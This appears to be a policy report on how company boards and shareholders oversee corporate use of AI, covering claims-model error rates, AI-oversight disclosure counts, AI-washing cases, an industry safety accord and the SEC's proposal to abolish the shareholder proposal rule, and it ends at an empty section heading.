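Suppose the insurer's managers ask the board to make the claims model permanent after a pilot. They report a saving of $10 million and an accuracy of 95%. At that accuracy, the model made 5,000 mistakes in the 100,000 requests it handled. It denied 10,000 of those requests. Every denial was correct if all the mistakes were wrongful approvals, but if they were all wrongful denials, half of the 10,000 patients refused care should have received it. The accuracy figure is the same in both cases, so directors need separate error rates for approvals and denials. They also need the rates for human reviewers on the same requests, because people make mistakes too.

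Appeals show directors only some of the wrong denials. If patients appeal and win about as often as in Medicare Advantage, they will appeal roughly 1,200 of the 10,000 denials and win 960 of those appeals. Assuming those appeals were decided correctly, at least 9.6% of the denials were wrong, but nobody has checked the 8,800 that patients didn't appeal.

The insurer could check the denials by having doctors review a random sample of 400 without seeing what the model had recommended. If the doctors disagreed with 80, the error rate across all the denials would be about 20%, give or take four percentage points. At half an hour per case, the review would take only 200 hours of doctors' time.

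Managers may reply that a doctor signs every denial. Directors should ask how long the doctors spend on each one and how often they overrule the model. If they almost never overrule it, the model may be very good, or the doctors may be signing without reading. Managers can find out by adding test cases where the model's recommendation is known to be wrong and counting how many the doctors catch. Directors should also ask what happens to staff who disagree with the software, since naviHealth's employees risked discipline for departing from the software's predictions.

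The board also needs to know whether the company can return to human review. While the insurer still employs its reviewers, it can switch off a faulty model in a day. Once it has dismissed 60 out of 100, it would have to hire and train replacements while requests piled up, and directors would be tempted to leave the model running. The board could avoid this by delaying job cuts until the doctors finish their review and by setting in advance an error rate at which the model is switched off. The effects on the remaining 40 reviewers matter for safety as well as fairness. If the model takes the easy requests, those reviewers will get only the hard ones and will make more mistakes unless they have more time per case.

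There is little evidence that boards receive this kind of information. Published surveys mostly ask directors how often they discuss AI or how well they understand it, and seldom ask whether they have seen an error rate. In Corporate Board Member's *What Directors Think 2026* (2026), 53% of directors said they don't often receive real-time data between meetings, though the question was about data in general. The survey covered more than 200 directors of public companies, according to Corporate Board Member's *How Boards Are Rethinking Risk, Data And AI*. A board that meets every two or three months and doesn't get data in between could learn of a jump in denials long after it began. The documents the Senate subcommittee obtained from health insurers describe detailed tests, but the people discussing them were managers. Some boards may ask for such figures without disclosing it.

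### How many companies report AI oversight

Published counts of AI oversight differ widely, mainly because they cover different companies and count different things. ISS covered 3,048 US companies, from the largest to quite small ones. Wenger covered only the S&P 100, which consists of very large US companies. Glass Lewis's *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends* (Castro, Çelikmen and colleagues, 2026) covers roughly the thousand largest US companies and large companies in Europe.

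The Conference Board (2025), a business research group, found that 72% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, named AI as a material risk in annual reports available by 15 August 2025. Its later figure for 2025 was 83% (PR Newswire, *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, 2026).

| Source | Companies and date | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISS | 3,048 US companies, January 2026 | Disclosed board-level oversight of AI | 8% |
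| ISS | Same | Disclosed an AI policy | 9% |
| ISS | Same | Disclosed at least one director with AI skills | 16% |
| Wenger | S&P 100, proxy statements for 2025 | Disclosed AI oversight by the full board or a committee | 54% |
| Wenger | S&P 100, 2025 | Had an AI policy or clearly described principles for using AI | 45% |
| Castro and colleagues | Russell 1000 companies with annual meetings up to June 2026 | Had an AI policy | About 21%, up from about 15% in 2025 |
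| Castro and colleagues | Large European companies, 2026 | Had board oversight of AI | About 70% |
| PR Newswire | S&P 500, 2025 | Disclosed AI as a risk | 83%, up from 12% in 2023 |
| PR Newswire | Directors of S&P 500 companies, 2025 | Disclosed AI expertise | 2.7% of directors, up from 1.5% in 2021 |

The two expertise figures are compatible. A large company has about ten directors, so the share of companies with at least one expert will be well above the share of directors who are experts. Only 128 of the companies ISS studied in the five leading sectors had more than one director with AI skills.

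Of the S&P 100 companies that disclosed board oversight of AI, 63% assigned it to a specific committee, which is about 34% of the whole S&P 100. The share is higher in the Fortune 100, the hundred largest US companies by revenue, where nearly half of boards have delegated AI to a committee such as audit or governance, according to Latham & Watkins' *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026). Mondaq cites a survey by the accounting firm EY in which roughly 40% of Fortune 100 companies had created committees or working groups "dedicated to AI governance". But in a National Association of Corporate Directors survey, also cited by Currier, only 6% had a dedicated AI committee. The gap is probably due partly to differences in whether the surveys count an audit committee that also handles AI, and partly to differences in company size.

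Large European companies appear to be ahead, at least in adopting AI policies. According to Castro and colleagues, more than half of those in continental Europe have one, up from about one in five in 2025, and more than four in ten in the UK have one.

### Why disclosure is weak evidence

Companies largely choose what they publish about their boards' work on AI. Some of the 92% of companies in the ISS study that disclosed no board oversight may have directors who question managers closely, while a committee at one of the 8% that did disclose it might spend ten minutes a year on the subject. In December 2025 an advisory committee to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, recommended that companies disclose how their boards oversee AI and how AI affects their operations. Such a rule would make counts of board oversight more complete, but they still wouldn't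 measure its quality.

S&P 100 disclosures suggest that board oversight of AI and AI policies are only loosely linked. Only 28% of companies disclosed both. About 52% of the companies that disclosed board oversight also disclosed a policy, compared with about 37% of the rest. Nearly half of the companies that claimed board oversight therefore disclosed no AI policy for their directors to enforce.

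InvestorDaily reports that ISS-Corporate, which sells governance advice to companies, considers a formal AI policy a better sign of maturity than board responsibility for AI. A policy at least gives employees something to follow. But Fowler (2026), in *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice*, describes a "massive disconnect" between companies' stated strategies and principles and what they carry out.

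Risk disclosures are even harder to interpret. Naming a risk also protects a company, because US law shields many forecasts from lawsuits if the company warned investors about what could go wrong. Once lawyers at a few companies have drafted a paragraph on AI, others can copy it. Fortune (2025) notes that the count uses a broad definition of AI that includes robotics and automation. The risks companies mentioned include bias and false outputs, but also competitive threats. A warning that rivals may adopt AI faster gives shareholders a reason to want more automation.

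Wenger suggests that Lockheed's full disclosure may explain why it, unlike Meta, received no shareholder proposals on AI. This is possible, but Meta would attract more proposals whatever it disclosed, because it uses AI in services that billions of people see.

Few studies link board structure to results. ISS found that companies with AI-skilled directors were more likely to have AI policies in the five sectors where both are most common, although many had the directors without the policies. We can infer little about harm from the existence of a policy. Currier mentions a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that found that companies with AI-savvy boards had a competitive advantage, but successful companies may find it easier to recruit such directors. Even if the directors did cause the success, a company can gain an advantage by automating in ways that hurt other people. A more useful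 study would track wrongful denials, accidents or successful complaints before and after boards added an expert or a committee.

### Paying for exaggerated claims

Companies can choose to say little about AI, but what they do say must not mislead investors. Exaggerating a company's use of AI is known as AI washing. The SEC brought its first AI-washing cases in March 2024 against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a total of $400,000 over false claims about using AI.

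A later case, against Presto Automation, concerned automation directly. Presto sold restaurants a voice system, Presto Voice, that took drive-through orders and promised to save staff time. According to the SEC's order, Presto misled investors about the product between November 2021 and May 2023. It did not disclose that the first systems it installed ran on another company's speech technology. It later claimed that its own version eliminated the need for human order-taking, although the vast majority of orders still needed human help. In January 2025 Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it not to break the rules again but imposed no fine.

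Presto could have avoided the second problem by telling investors that people helped take the orders. It could also have removed those people and let the software work alone. Its statement would then have been true, and the SEC would have had no case on that point, even if more customers got the wrong food. Removing human workers in the same way at a health insurer would have much worse consequences.

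Shareholders can also sue on their own behalf. In a securities class action, investors who bought shares at similar times sue together, usually after the price has fallen. To win under the main antifraud rule, they must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement that mattered to investors, and that they lost money when the truth came out. If false claims about AI raised a share's price from $85 to $100, an investor who paid $100 can seek up to $15 per share after the price falls back.

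Investors filed 15 AI-related securities class actions in the first half of 2026, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings Surge in the First Half of 2026* (2026). That is 25% more than in the first half of 2025. At the same pace, the total for 2026 would be almost double the 16 filed in 2025. But filings slowed during 2025, from 12 in the first half to four in the second, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings 2025 Year in Review*.

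InvestmentNews' *AI lawsuits surge to dominate securities class action filings in 2026* (2026) reports that AI-related securities class actions made up 13% of core filings in the first half of 2026 but nearly three-quarters of the alleged investor losses. In Bloomberg Law's *Big Stock Drops, AI Shape Trends in 2026 Investor Class Actions* (2026), Joseph Grundfest of Stanford Law School attributes the imbalance to "a small number of high-impact matters". The losses are falls in market value, and investors usually recover only a small part of them. The largest group of suits concerned AI development, followed by data centres and AI hardware, according to CFO Dive (2026). Few of the suits seem to be about companies that used AI to replace their staff.

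The insurer's liability to investors would depend more on what it told them than on its model. If it said that doctors examined every denial when they did not, it could owe investors money once the truth emerged. The suit would give it a reason to either employ the doctors or stop making the claim. If it instead disclosed that software made most denials and that it had never checked how many were wrong, investors would have no case under this law, though patients might still sue and regulators might object.

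The insurer could also say nothing about its claims model. In Macquarie v. Moab Partners (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under the main antifraud rule over silence alone. They must show that the omission made some other statement misleading. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the insurer to publish less about the model, which would make it harder for shareholders to object to it.

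### Outside auditors and the White House accord

Directors who distrust managers' figures can ask someone outside the company to check them. US law requires an outside audit of a listed company's accounts, and the auditor reports to the board's audit committee. No general US rule requires an outside audit of AI. New York City's bias audits cover hiring tools, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Illinois has introduced safety audits and that California has created a process for validating AI auditors. A company that merely uses a claims model can usually decide whether to hire an auditor, what the auditor tests and whether to publish the result.

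The White House Accord on Super Intelligence brings outside auditors and boards together, although only for the companies that signed it. President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary agreement on 29 September 2026. It covers frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out its four layers of control:

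1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, and makes sure that they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

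Under this arrangement, the committee would hear from the auditor as well as from the managers who built the model, so managers would have less control over what reached directors than they do in ordinary board reporting. The auditor would need access to the company's tests and freedom to report unwelcome results for this to work.

The accord neither establishes a common government-appointed auditor nor prescribes a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, so they will help write the rules by which auditors judge them. Crowell & Moring point out that these meetings may also raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Companies that want to act more carefully together, so that none loses out to its rivals, will have to consider that legal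 risk.

The accord's reach beyond the six companies is also unclear. Its text refers to companies "training and deploying" frontier models. Few companies train such models, but many deploy them, and an insurer that buys one to review claims could be among them. However, the insurer has not signed the accord, which creates no regulatory requirements even for the companies that did. The risks it lists are mainly cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that act in unintended ways, none of which covers a model that denies care as its owner intended.

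The government and the companies have since taken some steps to carry out the accord. The White House's AI task force formally adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), and on 3 December its members met representatives of the companies, with SpaceX attending for xAI. At that meeting, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce how they would put controls in place, all by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The wording on boards is weaker, since the companies "will aim" to have an independent committee meet by that date to review compliance.

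## How a shareholder proposal reaches a vote

Shareholders who want a company to disclose more about its AI can ask other shareholders to vote for a proposal requesting it. Few shareholders attend the annual meeting. Most vote by proxy, filling in a card that authorises someone else, usually a company official, to cast their votes. A proposal that is not on the company's card will therefore get few votes. Since 1942 the SEC has required companies to include qualifying shareholder proposals in their own voting materials, currently under Rule 14a-8. In September 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing that rule.

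### From filing to the ballot

Under the SEC's rule, a shareholder can submit a proposal after owning at least $2,000 of the company's shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one year. Before the SEC changed the rule in 2020, holding $2,000 for one year was enough. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) limits each shareholder to one proposal per meeting and each proposal to 500 words, including the supporting argument.

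Suppose the hypothetical insurer files its voting materials on 20 April every year. A shareholder who wants a report on its claims model must submit the proposal by 21 December, 120 days before the filing, and offer times to discuss it. The insurer can include the proposal in its voting materials, offer the shareholder something to withdraw it, or try to exclude it. To exclude it, the insurer must send its reasons to the SEC and the shareholder by 30 January, 80 days before the filing.

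Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *In A Historic Change, SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026) counts 13 grounds for excluding a shareholder proposal and says the company must show that one applies. Until late 2025, companies usually sent a no-action request asking SEC staff to confirm that they would not object to the exclusion. Staff handled well over 100 of these requests a year. Their answers had no legal force, but A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) explains that companies and shareholders generally treated them as final.

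While a no-action request was pending, neither side knew whether the proposal would reach a vote, so both had a reason to negotiate. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies withdrew about 80 requests in the 2025 season, roughly a fifth of the total. A company often withdraws its request because the shareholder has agreed to drop the proposal. UnitedHealth's promise to publish a report on its AI guidelines also came from a negotiated withdrawal.

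If the proposal goes ahead, the board can print its reasons for opposing it. The rule sets no word limit for this statement, but the company must send the shareholder a copy at least 30 days before filing. The shareholder or a representative must then present the proposal at the meeting.

The vote is usually advisory, because state law gives the board the power to manage the company. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026), the SEC concluded that shareholders generally can't order a company to act, except by amending its by-laws, so nearly all proposals "request" or "recommend" action. In the 2026 season, 36 of the first 425 proposals put to a vote won a majority. A board can refuse to act even after a majority vote, but shareholders may retaliate by voting against directors the following year.

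A company can also exclude a proposal if shareholders have recently voted on the same subject and the latest vote drew less than 5% support if there has been one vote, 15% if two, or 25% if three or more. Median support for AI proposals in 2026 was about 10%, so a proposal with typical support could be resubmitted once before a company could exclude it on these grounds.

### Ordinary business and micromanagement

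The most important exclusion for automation, which the SEC added in 1954, covers proposals about a company's "ordinary business". Its rationale is that shareholders can't sensibly solve everyday business problems at an annual meeting. In 1998 the SEC said it would consider both a proposal's subject and how closely the proposal tried to control the company. The SEC considers some subjects, such as hiring and dismissing employees and keeping suppliers, too basic to daily management for shareholders to oversee directly. A proposal micromanages if it probes too deeply into complex matters on which shareholders as a group can't make an informed judgment.

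Replacing claims reviewers with a vendor's software involves both dismissals and suppliers, so a proposal about it is ordinary business by default. It can still reach the ballot if it focuses on a social issue significant enough to "transcend" daily management. The SEC took decades to accept this exception. The Congressional Research Service recounts that in 1951 SEC staff sided with the bus company Greyhound against a proposal that it consider ending racially segregated seating in the southern United States. The staff considered the proposal a general social question, although it concerned how Greyhound treated its own passengers.

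A shareholder of the insurer would have to word a proposal carefully. A demand that the model wrongly deny no more than 2% of requests would probably count as micromanagement. A request for the number of reviewers the insurer plans to dismiss would probably concern ordinary management of the workforce. A request for a report on how the board oversees the model, and on the risks to patients, would stand a better chance. But the insurer could write such a report without revealing how often the model is wrong.

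In 2023, index funds run by the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, used these rules to ask Apple to report on its use of AI in its business operations and disclose any ethical guidelines. They asked Disney for similar disclosures and an account of the board's role. The supporting arguments included the risk of mass layoffs, faked political content and the use of performers' voices and likenesses without their consent (Tonkovic, 2024).

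Apple and Disney asked SEC staff to let them exclude the proposals. In correspondence that the SEC (2024) published with its decision, Apple's lawyers argued that AI was a choice of technology like any other. Staff had previously let companies exclude proposals about smart electricity meters and fuel-cell trains. The lawyers also argued that replacing workers was a long-standing business issue that arose with or without AI. They objected that the proposal would micromanage the company, because a report on all of Apple's uses of AI could cover anything from product research to building security. Disney argued that AI was simply the latest advance in workforce technology.

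On 3 January 2024 the staff refused both requests. They told Apple that the proposal "transcends ordinary business matters" and did not seek to micromanage the company, but gave no further explanation. So we can't tell whether automating jobs would have been enough to transcend ordinary business without the concerns about elections and performers. The broad wording that Apple complained about may have helped the AFL-CIO, since it left Apple free to decide what to put in the report.

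The rulings also gave the AFL-CIO more leverage in negotiations. According to Reuters' *US regulator denies Apple, Disney bids to skip votes on AI*, the AFL-CIO had AI proposals pending at four other technology companies, and an official in its investment office said the rulings could lead to agreements.

### How the SEC withdrew

Staff decided the Apple and Disney cases under guidance the SEC had issued in 2021, which said a proposal could avoid the ordinary business exclusion by raising an issue of broad importance to society. Proxy Preview's *2025 Update on SEC Rules for Shareholder Proposals* (2025) reports business groups' complaint that the issue no longer had to be significant to the company receiving the proposal. In February 2025 staff withdrew the guidance and went back to asking whether an issue was significant for the particular company.

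Apple would probably still have lost under the new guidance, because its own lawyers had called AI integral to virtually all its products. A restaurant chain that uses AI to schedule its employees' shifts could more easily argue that the issue was not significant for its business, even if many chains did the same and millions of workers were affected.

On 17 November 2025, SEC staff announced that they would stop answering most no-action requests for the coming season, citing a backlog after a government shutdown. Keel, May and colleagues (2026) report in *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* that staff instead sent a letter saying they would not object if a company stated without qualification that it had a reasonable basis for excluding a proposal. Staff did not check whether the company was right. They sent such letters in response to 158 of about 191 exclusion notices in the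 2026 season.

The SEC staff offered to keep answering requests on one ground, that a proposal was improper under state law. In October 2025, SEC chairman Paul Atkins had suggested that companies could use this ground to exclude all advisory proposals. He expressed "high confidence" that staff would agree if a company's lawyers advised that Delaware law did not allow such proposals. No company had tried this when Zepralka and colleagues reviewed the season.

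On 14 August 2026 the staff stopped answering requests of any kind. Companies must still give notice 80 days ahead and explain their reasons. Keel and colleagues expect this final step to change little in practice, because a letter that staff sent without reviewing the company's case already gave the company almost no legal support.

Companies did not use their new freedom to exclude far more proposals. IR Impact's *SEC steps back as proxy referee* (2026) cites a Reuters count in which companies had printed 66% of known proposals by 15 June 2026, up from 59% a year earlier. At least eight companies gave notice that they would exclude proposals and then printed them anyway, perhaps because they feared being sued. Shareholders filed six lawsuits over exclusions, after decades with hardly any. A&O Shearman reports that three settled, the shareholder prevailed in one and the companies essentially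 prevailed in two, although one of these two was still pending. AT&T agreed to print a request for data on workforce diversity shortly after several New York pension funds sued.

But shareholders also submitted fewer proposals, about 789 in 2026 compared with 951 in 2025, according to Zepralka and colleagues. A&O Shearman's smaller count fell by 19%, to 627. In that count, social proposals fell by about a third, while proposals on corporate governance rose by about a fifth. A&O Shearman suggest that shareholders moved to subjects that companies can't easily exclude. If so, the higher share of proposals that companies printed is less reassuring, because shareholders may not have filed the ones they expected companies to exclude. Proposals on AI, however, rose from 18 in 2025 to 20 in 2026.

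Amazon is the clearest example of a company that benefited from the change. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) reports that Amazon tried to exclude 12 proposals in 2025. SEC staff agreed on five, shareholders withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none of the seven went to a vote, so it kept about as many off the ballot as in 2025 but had no failures. One of the four proposals it failed to exclude in 2025 concerned AI. Rinkerman's *AI Proxy Wars* (2025) describes it as asking how Amazon would meet its climate commitments given the energy demands of its planned data centres. Shareholders voted on it again in 2026.

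Other technology companies didn't follow Amazon. Alphabet gave notice of one exclusion in each year, while Meta went from two to none.

### The case for abolishing the rule

On 16 September 2026 the SEC published *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), which would leave shareholder proposals to state law and companies' own governing documents. The SEC mainly argues that it never had the authority to make the rule. Section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets the SEC regulate how companies and investors solicit proxies. The SEC now reads this as a power to ban misleading statements and require disclosure, but not to determine what shareholders may vote on. The SEC responded to the rule's long history by saying that "longevity is not a substitute for legal authority", as quoted in National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Rule 14a-8*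 (2026).

Opponents of the SEC's new, narrow reading of the statute can cite SEC v. Transamerica (1947), in which a federal appeals court upheld the SEC's authority. They can also cite the SEC's original reasoning from the early 1940s, that a company misled shareholders if its voting materials left out a proposal that managers knew would come up at the meeting. A rule against that kind of omission is a disclosure rule, so it fits even the narrow reading. Their case is weaker for what the SEC has added since, because the ownership tiers and most of the exclusions do more than prevent misleading omissions and do not come from state law. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so they would give the SEC's new interpretation no special weight.

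The SEC could lose the argument about its authority and still abolish the rule, because it also gives separate policy reasons. It argues that proposals have become expensive and numerous, that most fail, and that shareholders use them to gain leverage in private negotiations. Katz, Tetelbaum and Braswell (2026), in *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*, report Atkins's complaint that one person was behind about 41% of the proposals voted on in the season, and that only 8% of his won a majority. Proposals in general succeed at about the same rate. If the number is the problem, the SEC could limit how many companies one person may target. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform* suggests another alternative, having staff review only exclusions that are contested or raise significant policy matters.

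The argument about leverage is more relevant to AI. The SEC regards deals made under threat of a vote as a departure from the rule's purpose. But an advisory proposal with 10% support has little force if it goes to a vote, and shareholders have won some AI disclosures because companies preferred to settle. Without the rule, a company could ignore most small shareholders who asked for such disclosures.

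In *Lobby Day*, McRitchie (2026), a shareholder activist and the plaintiff in McRitchie v. Zuckerberg, sets out the cost argument against abolishing the shareholder proposal rule. He reports that the SEC expects abolition to save about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal, but puts no dollar value on any benefit of the rule. He argues that a proposal takes up only about a page in a document the company already sends, and gives the company an early warning of problems. The SEC's figure is a more plausible estimate of the full cost, since companies also pay lawyers and spend managers' time on proposals. But $49,000 is small next to the $10 million a year that the insurer hopes to save from its claims model.

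Opponents also cite evidence that proposals make companies more valuable. Economists Vicente Cuñat, Mireia Giné and Maria Guadalupe compared governance proposals that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed. Companies on either side of the 50% line are much alike, so a difference in their share prices after the vote is probably due to the result. Passing a proposal raised the share price by 1.3% more than market movements would predict. Because the vote is advisory and investors know the board may ignore it, the estimated gain from adopting a proposal was larger, about 2.8%.

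McRitchie also cites a study by SEC staff on proxy access, which lets large, long-term shareholders list their own director candidates on the company's ballot. Share prices rose by about half a percent when shareholders announced proposals for it, and the practice spread from six companies to about 800. Advisory proposals can therefore change what companies do, at least on governance changes that investors widely support.

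We can learn little about AI from either study. Cuñat and colleagues' method relies on close votes, and no AI proposal in the 2026 season had received more than 26% of the vote when Zepralka and colleagues counted. Even a good estimate would measure only shareholders' gains. If the insurer profits from wrongful denials, a proposal that ended them could lower its share price and look like a failure by this measure.

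### What would remain

The public comment period on the SEC's plan closed on 20 November 2026. By 1 December the SEC had not held a final vote, and opponents normally cannot challenge a rule in court until it is final. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, in *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026), considers approval likely because all the current commissioners are Republicans. A&O Shearman doubts that a final decision will affect the 2027 proxy season, while McRitchie warns that the vote could come before the season. Experts quoted by Webb and Gambetta in *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (2026) say litigation could then put the change on hold.

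Without the rule, shareholders could still present proposals that state law allows. But as Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026) explains, they would generally have to prepare and send out their own voting materials, unless state law or the company's by-laws required the company to print the proposal. The SEC argues that electronic delivery has made this easier. Shareholders would also have to meet the deadlines and information requirements in each company's by-laws, which the board can often change without shareholder approval.

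State corporate codes do not address whether shareholders may present advisory proposals, and the SEC has assumed that they can. About 65% of S&P 500 companies had Delaware charters in 2024, so the answer would depend largely on Delaware's courts and legislature.

Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of US politics, reports that a new Texas law could require investors to hold as much as $1 million in shares to file a proposal, 500 times the SEC's lowest threshold. A listed company has to opt in to these limits, which also require the shareholder to seek votes from the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. It is unclear whether a company can rely on the limits while Rule 14a-8 remains in force, because the court in Transamerica refused to let a company's by-law override the federal rule. Investors fear a "race to the bottom" in which states compete for companies by restricting shareholders.

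The SEC would also give managers more power over proposals they leave off the company's card. Suppose a pension fund pays to send its own card to the insurer's shareholders, asking them to support a report on wrongful denials. Holders of 30 million shares return it, voting 25 million for and 5 million against. Holders of another 60 million shares return only the company's card, which does not list the proposal. Under the current Rule 14a-4(c), the company can't vote those 60 million shares on the proposal if the fund has given proper notice and approached the holders of enough shares to pass it. If only votes for and against count, the proposal passes.

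Under the SEC's amendment, the company could vote the 60 million shares itself. It would have to describe the proposal briefly, disclose how it planned to vote, and provide a box that shareholders could tick to withhold their shares. If holders of 3 million shares ticked the box, the company could cast the other 57 million against, and the proposal would lose by 62 million to 25 million. Professional investors would probably notice the box, but many individuals might not. SEC staff have separately approved programmes in which small investors let the company vote their shares as management recommends. The SEC defends the amendment in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) by arguing that companies now feel compelled to print proposals they have no legal duty to include.

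If shareholders lost access to the ballot, some of their pressure on companies would take other forms. Corso (2026), in *SEC Told Axing Proposal Rule Could Spur Shareholder Suits*, reports warnings to the SEC that shareholders may sue more often. Large pension funds could pay for their own campaigns on AI, but most individuals and small religious investors could not. Activist hedge funds, which often want a company to cut costs faster, would lose little because they already pay for their own campaigns to replace directors.

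## What shareholders have asked about AI since 2023, and how they voted

Shareholders have mostly asked companies to write reports about AI. *Unveiling Key Trends in AI Shareholder Proposals* (Cavé, Hearon and O'Brien, 2024) examines 23 proposals submitted at US companies between January 2023 and June 2024. In 21, the filers asked for a report, and in the other two they asked the board to change who oversees AI. No filer asked a company to switch off a system or keep people in a particular job. The SEC's limits on proposals that deal with ordinary business or micromanage a company give filers good reason to avoid such demands.

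### Who asked for what

In 2019 a shareholder asked Amazon to report on the human rights risks of its facial recognition software, and in 2022 Meta received a request about the effects of its targeted advertising. These earliest requests had little to do with work. All the 2023 proposals in Cavé and colleagues' sample went to Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Union funds became the most active filers in 2024, the year after Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike partly over AI.

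| Request | Examples of filers | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how the company uses AI and on its ethical guidelines | The AFL-CIO's index funds; New York City's pension funds; SHARE, a Canadian non-profit that represents investors | Apple, Netflix, Disney, Comcast, Warner Bros. Discovery; Paramount; UnitedHealth |
| Report on misinformation that AI creates or spreads | Arjuna Capital, a socially responsible investment firm | Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft |
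| Report on human rights risks, such as surveillance and discriminatory advertising | Harrington Investments; two religious investors, the American Baptist Home Mission Society and Mercy Investment Services | Amazon, Meta |
| Report on the data that companies use to train AI | The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative group | Alphabet, Meta |
| Report on the energy or water that data centres use | Mercy and a client of the campaign group As You Sow; NorthStar Asset Management; the conservative investor Inspire Investing | Amazon; Digital Realty; Alphabet |
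| Change which directors oversee AI | Trillium Asset Management; the AFL-CIO | Alphabet; Amazon |
| Report on, or give workers a say in, what AI and automation do to jobs | The Teamsters union; United for Respect, which campaigns for retail workers | Chipotle; Walmart, Amazon |

Filers on the political left and right sometimes want similar things. The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), which campaigns against companies' climate commitments, asked Alphabet and Meta to assess the risks of using outside data unethically, a request many socially responsible funds would also support.

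Few shareholders have filed proposals at companies that only buy AI and use it in place of staff. According to Glass Lewis, almost all the 2025 and 2026 proposals about AI use that didn't go to Alphabet, Amazon or Meta went to other technology companies or similar businesses. The three exceptions it lists are the conglomerate Berkshire Hathaway in 2025, and Walmart and the electricity company Southern in 2026. UnitedHealth received a proposal in 2024, but it never reached a vote.

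Canadian filers have spread their requests more widely. *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that MÉDAC, a Quebec investor rights group, urged 14 companies, including big banks and grocery chains, to sign the Canadian government's code of conduct for AI. Shareholders voted the proposal down at nine of them. MÉDAC withdrew it at others, including the financial group Power Corporation, after talks with the companies.

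### From 43% to single digits

The highest vote so far was 43.3%, at Netflix in June 2024, for a proposal from the AFL-CIO's index funds. It asked for a report on how Netflix used AI, the board's role in overseeing it, and any ethical guidelines. Governance Intelligence's *AI ethics proposal attracts support among Netflix shareholders* (2024) sets out both sides' arguments. As at Apple and Disney, the funds warned of mass layoffs and deepfakes. They also argued that guidelines could help Netflix avoid strikes and lawsuits. The board replied that the proposal did not define AI or say which parts of the business the report should cover, and that publishing so much might reveal confidential plans. It added that Netflix already had guidelines for some AI tools, which it used to help employees and creators rather than replace their work.

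A similar request at Apple won 37.5% of the vote. PRI's *Report on the use of AI at APPLE INC* records why some investors supported it. The asset manager Candriam wrote that Apple's existing guidelines did not specifically address harms from AI, and that in its experience the most open technology companies also behaved best. Anima, an Italian fund manager, said it could not evaluate Apple's risks without more disclosure. Neither mentioned layoffs, although the AFL-CIO had. The votes at Apple and Netflix therefore don't show that shareholders opposed replacing workers.

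Later results were much lower. *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* (Mishra, 2026) puts average support for AI proposals across US companies at 7.8% in the first half of 2026, down from 10.4% a year earlier. *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (Westcott, 2026) reports one of the higher results, 22.5% support for a proposal seeking a report on water risks at Digital Realty, which owns data centres. At the low end, a proposal asking Walmart for a report on AI and its workforce received 4.95% (Walmart, 2026).

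| Year | Company | Request | Votes in favour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Netflix | Report on AI use, ethics and the board's role | 43.3% | Governance Intelligence |
| 2024 | Apple | Report on AI use and ethics | 37.5% | PRI |
| 2024 | Chipotle | Report on AI, automation and the workforce | Between 10% and 20% | Cavé and colleagues |
| 2024 | Alphabet, Amazon and Meta | Average for AI proposals | 21.4% | Glass Lewis |
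| 2025 | Amazon | Report on data centres and climate goals | 20.1% | Glass Lewis |
| 2025 | Alphabet, Amazon and Meta | Average for AI proposals | 9.8% | Glass Lewis |
| 2026 | Digital Realty | Report on water risks | 22.5% | Westcott |
| 2026 | Amazon | Report on data centres and climate goals | 18.4% | Glass Lewis |
| 2026 | Walmart | Report on AI, automation and the workforce | 4.95% | Walmart |
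| 2026 | Alphabet | Make the audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7% | Glass Lewis |
| 2026 | Alphabet, Amazon and Meta | Average for AI proposals | 7.6% | Glass Lewis |

Counts for the first half of the year leave out Microsoft, which holds its annual meeting in December.

### Automation and jobs

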